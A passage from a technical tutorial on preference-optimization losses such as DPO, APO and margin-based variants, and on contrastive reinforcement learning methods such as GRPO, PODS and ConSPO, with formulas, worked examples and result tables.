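A possible but untested explanation follows from the softmax table. Lowering the probability of an unlikely answer concentrates probability on what the model already prefers. A competent model's average sample then improves because the model makes fewer random slips. Lowering the probability of a likely answer spreads probability out, which would explain why the 14B student's answers seemed to become more varied when it trained against its own failures. If this explanation is right, squeezing reduces variety before it reduces accuracy, and it does the most damage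 where the model's current favorite is the habit the developer wants to change.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

The simplest repair is to add an SFT term, which directly raises the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts a penalty inside the DPO loss instead. The penalty applies only while the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start:

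$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the chosen response shouldn't always rise. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and the chosen responses are worth 8, making them likelier would make the model worse. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore comes in two main versions. Write $r_c$ and $r_r$ for beta times the change in each response's log-probability since the start, so that the margin is $r_c - r_r$. Then

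$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data in which the chosen responses are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the ones in the data.

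The table compares the losses on the two cases from the start of this section. It uses $\beta = 0.1$, with $\lambda = 0.05$ for the SFT term and $\lambda = 0.5$ for DPO-Positive. The SFT term counts only the change since the start of training.

| Loss | Before training | Chosen −2, rejected −10 | Chosen +4, rejected −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| DPO with SFT term | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
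| DPO-Positive | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

With these settings, only DPO-Positive counts the fall in the chosen response's probability as a step backward. APO-zero's loss is nearly the same in the two cases at this size of change. Its first step also points in the same direction as DPO's, because both responses start with the same weight, so overlapping gradients can still lower the chosen response's probability. APO-zero corrects for this only later, by shifting weight toward the response that has moved less. APO-down's first step consists entirely of lowering the rejected response's probability.

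Adding an SFT term to protect the chosen response can also raise the rejected one. In the entanglement example where both responses fell, an SFT term with $\lambda$ at 0.05 doubles the weight on the chosen response's gradient at the first step. The chosen response then rises by 3 and the rejected one by 1. As the pair's DPO weight shrinks, the SFT term makes up more and more of the training, which turns into imitation. The SFT term is therefore a poor choice for pairs from two weak teachers, where imitating the chosen responses made the student worse.

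*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* compared ten losses on a summarization task. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall. With DPO-Positive and three losses that include an SFT term, the chosen response's log-probability rose consistently. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out pairs with similar responses increased refusals more. I would therefore improve the pairs first and use the SFT term as an additional safeguard.

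We can check D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rule for choosing between the APO versions against their results. The table gives the average change over all 18 checkpoints on the June and August versions of MixEval-Hard.

| Pairs | Chosen responses compared with the model's own | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judged | mostly from weaker models | −0.74 / +2.85 | −1.99 / +1.26 | +0.64 / +3.52 |
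| On-policy judged | slightly better | +0.56 / +2.71 | +0.02 / +2.19 | +1.60 / +3.06 |
| CLAIR revisions | better | −1.68 / +2.77 | +2.93 / +4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |

The rule works well in the first and last rows. Choosing APO-down for the CLAIR pairs would have lowered scores on both tests by about 8 points. For the on-policy pairs, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero because it produced the best single checkpoint, but APO-down did better on average. When the chosen responses are only slightly better than the model's own, the choice of loss may not matter much.

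A developer can apply the rule by having a judge compare a hundred chosen responses with the model's own answers. Plain SFT on the chosen responses did better than every contrastive loss on the pairs with unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers. APO-down lowered the June score by 12.5 points on average, more than any other combination.

### Losses that use the width of the gap

Plain DPO treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. Several losses instead give each pair a target, an amount by which the margin should exceed zero. The earliest of those compared here comes from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*:

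$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(q_c-q_r)$$

Here $q_c - q_r$ is the quality gap, $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The pair's weight becomes $\sigma(\Delta-m)$. At the first step, a pair with a target of 2 has a weight of 0.88, and one with a target of 0.2 has a weight of 0.55. Pairs with a wider quality gap therefore start with more weight and keep it for longer.

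Later methods set targets from the model's own probabilities. Most build on SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of each response. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which adjusts the target for each pair in a batch. It raises the target for pairs the model already separates clearly and lowers it for ambiguous pairs, on the theory that these are more often mislabeled. A penalty keeps the targets from differing too much.

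Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, do nearly the opposite. They turn the model's preference into a ratio between −1 and 1:

$$\rho = \frac{a_c-a_r}{|a_c+a_r|}$$

where $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token. The loss is the squared distance between this ratio and a single target, $\xi$, except that a pair past the target has almost no gradient. They set $\xi$ high enough that 95% to 99.9% of the pairs start below it. With $\xi$ at 0.35, a pair with averages of −0.9 and −1.0 gets about 14 times as strong a push as one with averages of −0.5 and −1.0, which has nearly reached the target.

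When Fan and colleagues removed the stopping rule, the loss pulled well-separated pairs back toward the target, and the LC win rate of a Llama 3 model dropped from 57.5 to 21.7. A loss that stops at a target might also limit the kind of overshooting seen with bold headings, but none of these papers tested that.

The most elaborate version comes from Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Human annotators had recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response, and this strength, $k$, sets the target. A small network also learns a scale $u$ for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, which should be larger where preferences are less certain:

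$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{m-\tau k}{u}\right)$$

If $\tau k$ is 1, the first training step weights a pair with a scale of 0.5 almost six times as heavily as a pair with a scale of 2. Most prompts have only one pair, which is not enough to estimate a separate scale for each prompt, so the network pools information across prompts. It learns from five auxiliary models, each trained on four fifths of the prompts and applied to the rest. The scale may therefore reflect those models' errors as well as human uncertainty. The best-performing version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length.

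| Method | Wide pairs | Narrow pairs | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO | higher target, stronger push | close to plain DPO | 57% to 100% of the best trade-offs in six small tests |
| γ-PO | higher target | lower target | 1.1 to 5.7 points of LC win rate over SimPO |
| ξ-DPO | almost no push past the target | strongest push | 1.9 to 3.3 points of LC win rate over SimPO |
| Uncertainty-normalized, with length correction | higher target | lower target, and a weaker push on uncertain prompts | preferred to DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts |

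γ-PO and ξ-DPO measure how wide a pair's gap is by the model's own probabilities, not by a judge's scores. A pair whose answers differ widely in quality can still have a narrow gap by this measure.

These gains are hard to compare. Amini and colleagues steered language models toward positive or less toxic text and checked which method gave the best combinations of score and closeness to the starting model. In the sentiment test, the same classifier labeled the pairs and graded the results. On AlpacaEval 2, three of γ-PO's four gains were below 2 points, and the raw win rates had standard errors of about 1.4 points. Its gains on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, were larger, at 2.2 to 6.7 points.

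Khorasani and colleagues also reran several older methods on human preference data. With Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model scored ODPO's answer above plain DPO's on 52.8% of 800 prompts and γ-PO's on 49.8%, where 50% means no difference. They trained each model once and didn't fully retune the older methods. β-DPO, one of those methods, won less than 9% of its comparisons and its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's, so at least that run clearly went wrong.

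In the paper's ablations, using preference strength (how much better the chosen response is) as a target, with nothing else changed, won 54.8% of comparisons against DPO. Adding the learned scale raised this to 55.8%, adding the length correction instead raised it to 56.6%, and adding both raised it to 65.3%. Preference strength alone therefore helped fairly little, which fits Lambert's report that the Llama 3 team dropped a similar term from its reward model.

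Wide and narrow pairs may also need different values of beta. In results that Fan and colleagues reproduce from the β-DPO paper, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on narrow-gap data and raised it from 7% to 31% on wide-gap data. Changing beta takes one line of code, so a developer should tune it before trying a new loss.

### What to log during training

The loss and the margin alone can't reveal likelihood displacement. A developer should also plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, using the same hundred or so held-out pairs throughout training. Many training libraries instead plot a "reward" for each response, which is beta times the change in its log-probability. With beta at 0.1, rewards of −0.2 and −1.0 mean that the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 2 and that of the rejected one by 10. For SimPO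 and some other losses, libraries plot averages per token, which aren't comparable with totals for whole responses.

| Pattern on held-out pairs | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | The loss is working as intended | Read samples, since a shortcut can look the same |
| Both fall, rejected faster | Common with DPO, and either benign or harmful | Find out which answers are gaining |
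| Both rise, chosen faster | The gradients overlap, and the chosen response has the longer one | In safety training, stop and check for unwanted answers |
| Both fall while the model's usual answers become likelier | Probably squeezing | Use rejected responses the model is more likely to write |
| The margin stays near zero | The answers are too similar, or the labels conflict | Check the labels and remove near ties |
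| The margin jumps within a few steps | The answers are very easy to tell apart, perhaps by style | Run the classifier check from the audit |

A small enough gradient step on a single pair can't lower the probability of its chosen response while raising that of its rejected response. If this happens to a pair in the training set, the gradients from other pairs are opposing its own, and its label is worth rechecking.

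The developer can see which answers are gaining probability by tracking the probability of a few fixed texts that aren't in any pair. For safety training, these should include some compliant answers to harmful requests. A rise in their probability would have revealed the problem in Razin and colleagues' experiment early on. The model's most likely answers from before training are also useful to track, because squeezing should make them more likely.

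Probability curves are an unreliable guide to whether training is helping the model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell in the two runs where Geng and colleagues' model pairs made the student worse, but Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw nearly the same healthy curves for pairs that helped the model and pairs that damaged it. At every checkpoint, the developer should therefore sample answers to a fixed set of prompts and measure the target attribute, the average length and, for any model that needs to refuse harmful requests, the refusal rate.

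## Contrast among a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning

DPO trains on pairs built beforehand. For mathematics and code, many developers instead have the model make several attempts at each problem during training. A program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones. The developer still has to decide which attempts to compare and how much weight to give each one.

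A popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each attempt gets a score $r_i$, and its advantage is that score compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

Every token in an attempt shares this advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

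Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one attempt is right, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.875/0.331, or +2.65, for the right attempt and −0.125/0.331, or −0.38, for each wrong one.

| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Weight of the group |
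|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column comes from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), which proves that GRPO is a comparison between right and wrong attempts. If a share $p$ of the attempts are right, GRPO maximizes

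$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar s_{\text{right}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score of each side, based on how much likelier the tokens have become since the model sampled them. The first step therefore follows the average gradient of the right attempts minus that of the wrong ones, which is a difference vector for a whole group. With two attempts, one right and one wrong, the weight is one half, the same as for a DPO pair before training.

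### Why methods drop uniform groups

If every attempt in a group is right, or every attempt is wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group adds nothing to the gradient but still takes up space in the batch, so many methods discard it, and some keep sampling until they have enough groups that contain both right and wrong attempts.

Larger groups of attempts are more likely to include both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem once in twenty tries on average, a pair of attempts will include both just under 10% of the time, eight attempts will do so 34% of the time, and 64 attempts will do so 96% of the time.

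### Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts

Training on 64 attempts per problem takes a lot of memory, although generating them takes fairly little. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, generate many attempts but train on only a few. Their method, PODS, keeps the subset whose scores have the largest variance and recalculates the advantages within it. They prove that this subset always consists of some number of the highest-scoring attempts and some number of the lowest-scoring ones. Selecting it is the closest counterpart in reinforcement learning to making preference pairs as different as possible.

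The PODS experiments used mathematics and chemistry problems and models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. In six setups, PODS reached 99% of GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as GRPO, and it often ended with higher accuracy.

Only part of this speed-up can be due to contrast. In the four setups with a single GPU, PODS chose from 32 or 64 attempts per problem, while plain GRPO generated only 8 or 16 and trained on all of them. In the setup with the largest speed-up, GRPO also trained on half as many attempts as PODS did. In the two setups with several GPUs, both methods generated 512 attempts. PODS trained on 128 of them, which reduced the compute needed for each update, and was 1.7 times as fast.

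A comparison of selection rules in one of the single-GPU setups is better evidence about contrast. Keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts worked better than keeping a random subset, an evenly spaced subset, or only the highest-scoring attempts. The last rule did worse because it left the model with no bad attempts to learn from.

But extreme scores don't require extreme texts. When answers are simply right or wrong, the highest-scoring attempts are just right ones and the lowest-scoring are just wrong ones. What the rule changes is the balance. Suppose 60 of 64 attempts are right and the developer keeps 16. A random subset would contain no wrong attempts 31% of the time, and so give no signal. PODS always keeps all four wrong attempts along with 12 right ones, which raises the group's weight from 0.24 to 0.43. This differs from pairing the best and worst answers by a reward model's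 score, where the very lowest-scoring answer may have some peculiar fault. (The scores in these experiments weren't purely right or wrong, since correct formatting could earn up to twice as many points as a correct answer. Some of the contrast was therefore about formatting.)

The method also has drawbacks. In the setup where Xu and colleagues varied how many attempts to generate and keep, accuracy was best with about 64 generated per problem and fell beyond 128, partly because generation became slow. Keeping four or fewer also lowered accuracy, and they recommend keeping a quarter to a half. The selected attempts no longer follow the model's own distribution, so the training is somewhat off-policy. All the tests used problems with checkable answers. Training a tone like warmth would need a judge to score the attempts, and selecting the highest and lowest scores would also select some of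 the judge's largest errors.

### Training on wrong attempts alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the contrast separately. They trained one copy of a model only on its correct attempts and another only on its incorrect ones, using 7,500 mathematics problems with eight attempts each. They then measured the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two benchmarks.

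| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 attempts | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

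On MATH, training only on wrong attempts gave 95% of GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy, although it never directly raised the probability of a right answer. It also preserved the model's ability to find a solution when given many tries, while training only on right attempts reduced it. The AIME results with 256 attempts are weak evidence, because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

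Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same softmax step that produces the squeezing effect. Here the step mostly spreads probability out, because the wrong attempts are fresh samples from the model and most of their tokens are likely. The freed probability goes to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model. Tokens with a probability close to 1, such as those required by grammar, hardly change in probability. Training on a problem stops once the model no longer gets it wrong.

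With unlimited fresh samples, pushing a model away from its wrong answers is the same as pushing it toward its right ones, so wrong attempts contain no information that right ones lack. The two differ in practice because the model makes only a few attempts per problem and updates several times on each batch. Making the one right attempt it sampled more likely also makes other right solutions less likely, while making a wrong attempt less likely makes them more likely.

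Training on wrong attempts also uses problems that GRPO can't learn from. Zhu and colleagues gave each wrong attempt a fixed score of −1 and didn't subtract the group mean, so a problem still contributed when all eight attempts were wrong. They didn't test how much of the gain came from those problems.

### When negatives alone fail

Zhu and colleagues report that performance dropped noticeably when they trained on wrong attempts alone for hundreds of steps. Including right attempts at a tenth of the weight prevented this. They also worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics, so the plausible alternatives to a wrong step were often correct.

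Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment with three models and got different results for each:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind of attempt alone, but less than with both. After training on wrong attempts only, it solved about as many problems in 32 tries as after ordinary training.
- A 7B model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind alone and improved steadily only with both.
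- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on wrong attempts alone and eventually produced garbled text. On right attempts alone, it learned to guess answers without reasoning.

We would expect the garbled text if training keeps moving probability away from likely tokens and nothing constrains where it goes. A correct attempt provides specific tokens for training to make more likely.

Tang and colleagues also varied the relative weight of right and wrong attempts in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model did best on validation problems when right attempts had half the weight of wrong ones. Extra weight on right attempts sped up learning on the training problems but made the answers less varied. Both studies therefore support using right and wrong attempts together, with more weight on the wrong ones, though they differ on how much more.

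### Should harder wrong attempts count for more?

GRPO gives every wrong attempt in a group the same advantage, whether it is nearly right or completely wrong. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach much more than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Near misses can also harm training. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes work by Deng and colleagues on models learning to use a search engine. When right and wrong attempts contained many of the same actions, lowering the probability of the wrong attempts also suppressed the correct behavior, and training collapsed. This resembles the gradient entanglement seen in DPO.

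*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* proposes ConSPO, which pushes down the likeliest wrong attempts most. It scores each attempt by its average log-probability per token and compares each right attempt with all the wrong ones in its group through InfoNCE, a softmax loss that concentrates on hard negatives. The loss also pushes a right attempt up more strongly if it is still no likelier than the wrong ones.

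| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Best other method | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |

These are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, using each method's best checkpoint. The gains are consistent, but a focus on hard negatives probably doesn't explain them. The experiments used a temperature of 10, at which a wrong attempt with an average log-probability of −0.2 gets only 5% more weight than one with −0.7. Lower temperatures made training less stable.

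The loss also changes how much each problem counts, which could matter more. With scores this close together after dividing by 10, a group with one right attempt out of eight gets a total push of about 0.88, and a group with seven right gets 0.50. GRPO gives both groups 0.33. ConSPO therefore shifts training toward problems the model rarely solves. Replacing its loss with GRPO's form of comparison lowered the 1.5B model's average from 44.4 to 42.7, but that replacement changed the weighting of both problems and attempts.

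ConSPO also subtracts a small amount from each correct attempt's score, rising from 0 to 0.01 during training. This amount is divided by a temperature of 10, so it can hardly affect anything. Yet removing it lowered the average by 0.3 points, and keeping it constant lowered the average by 0.5. Differences of that size are probably chance.

### When one wrong answer gives the wrong signal

GRPO doesn't identify which tokens in an attempt made it right or wrong. One remedy is to show the model a correct solution as a hint and measure how much the hint changes the probability of each token in the model's own attempt. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that the hint mostly affects the probabilities of stylistic words. The average change in log-probability was 0.263 for words such as "wait" and "therefore", but only 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols.

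They remove this incidental difference by also giving the model a wrong solution, in exactly the same template, and subtracting:

$$e_t = \log\pi(y_t\mid\text{right hint}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid\text{wrong hint})$$

Here $y_t$ is a token in the attempt. Because both hints make the model more assertive, much of that effect cancels. The result adjusts the size of the GRPO advantage for each token but can't reverse its sign.

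For a right attempt, $e_t$ should be positive on average, and it was for 98.9% of those tested. For a wrong attempt it should be negative, but whether it is depends on the wrong hint. Right solutions tend to resemble one another, but a solution can be wrong in many ways, so the hint may contain a different mistake from the attempt. In that case, the hint doesn't support the attempt's tokens, and $e_t$ can be positive or negative.

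Leyi Pan and colleagues tested the worst case by having a judge model choose the least similar wrong hint for each wrong attempt. The signal then had the wrong sign in 51% of cases. Averaging the probabilities under several randomly chosen wrong hints reduced the share of wrong signs to less than 8%.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose a mistaken token has a probability of 0.10 with the right hint and 0.05 with a wrong hint that contains a different mistake. Then $e_t$ is log(0.10/0.05), or +0.69, and the mistake looks like a good step. Suppose we add three more wrong hints. One contains the same mistake and gives the token a probability of 0.90, while the other two give it 0.05. The average across the four wrong hints is 0.26, so the one matching hint is enough to lower $e_t$ to −0.97.

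The drop from 51% to 8% overstates the benefit of averaging, because the single hints were the worst available and the averaged ones were chosen at random. Leyi Pan and colleagues don't give the error rate for a single random hint, but they did train Qwen3-4B with one.

| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.0 | 63.1 |
| Right hint only | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| Right hint and one wrong hint | 76.8 | 64.4 |
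| Right hint and four wrong hints | 78.4 | 68.2 |

With one wrong hint, the method did about as well as plain GRPO, and most of its advantage came from using several. Scoring tokens with all the hints took only 14 seconds of an 892-second training step.

### What this means for a single rejected response

A preference pair is labeled correctly as long as the chosen response is right and the rejected one is wrong, whatever the mistake. But the pair contains only one mistake, and lowering its probability can raise the probability of others. A developer who relies on one rejected response per prompt is therefore assuming that it fails the way the model usually does.

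Pairing the same chosen response with several rejected ones reduces that risk. The average difference vector is then the chosen response's gradient minus the average gradient of the rejected responses, much as in GRPO. Averaging preserves the faults that the rejected responses share but shrinks the peculiarities of each one, by about half with four unrelated responses. It doesn't shrink the chosen response's peculiarities, so using more than one chosen response also helps.

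More rejected responses don't always help. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, adding a second wrong solution per prompt slightly lowered the average score, so the quality of the rejected responses still matters. For the warmer assistant, the developer could sample a dozen answers to each prompt and keep three or four that are cold in different ways, such as one that dismisses the user's worry, one that ignores it and one that lectures.
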